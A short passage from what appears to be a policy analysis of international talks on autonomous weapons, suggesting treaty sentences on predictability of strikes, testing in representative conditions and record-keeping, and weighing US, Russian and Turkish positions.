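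A drafter in the new round might therefore do best to replace the adjectives with the requirements they were meant to express. One sentence could prohibit an attack unless the weapon's users can reasonably anticipate what it will strike in that place and period. Another could require them to base this judgment on tests in representative conditions, and a third could adopt the proposal on keeping records. The second sentence would be close to what the United States and Russia have said they could accept, since the United States has already offered wording that ties understanding and testing to the rules on attack, and Russia has proposed its own text on testing in the expected operational environment. The first would be harder to agree on because it is close to the prohibition that the United States considers unnecessary. The third might be the easiest, as long as the text makes clear that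 states need not share their records, because Türkiye has already objected to any duty to share source code or training data.
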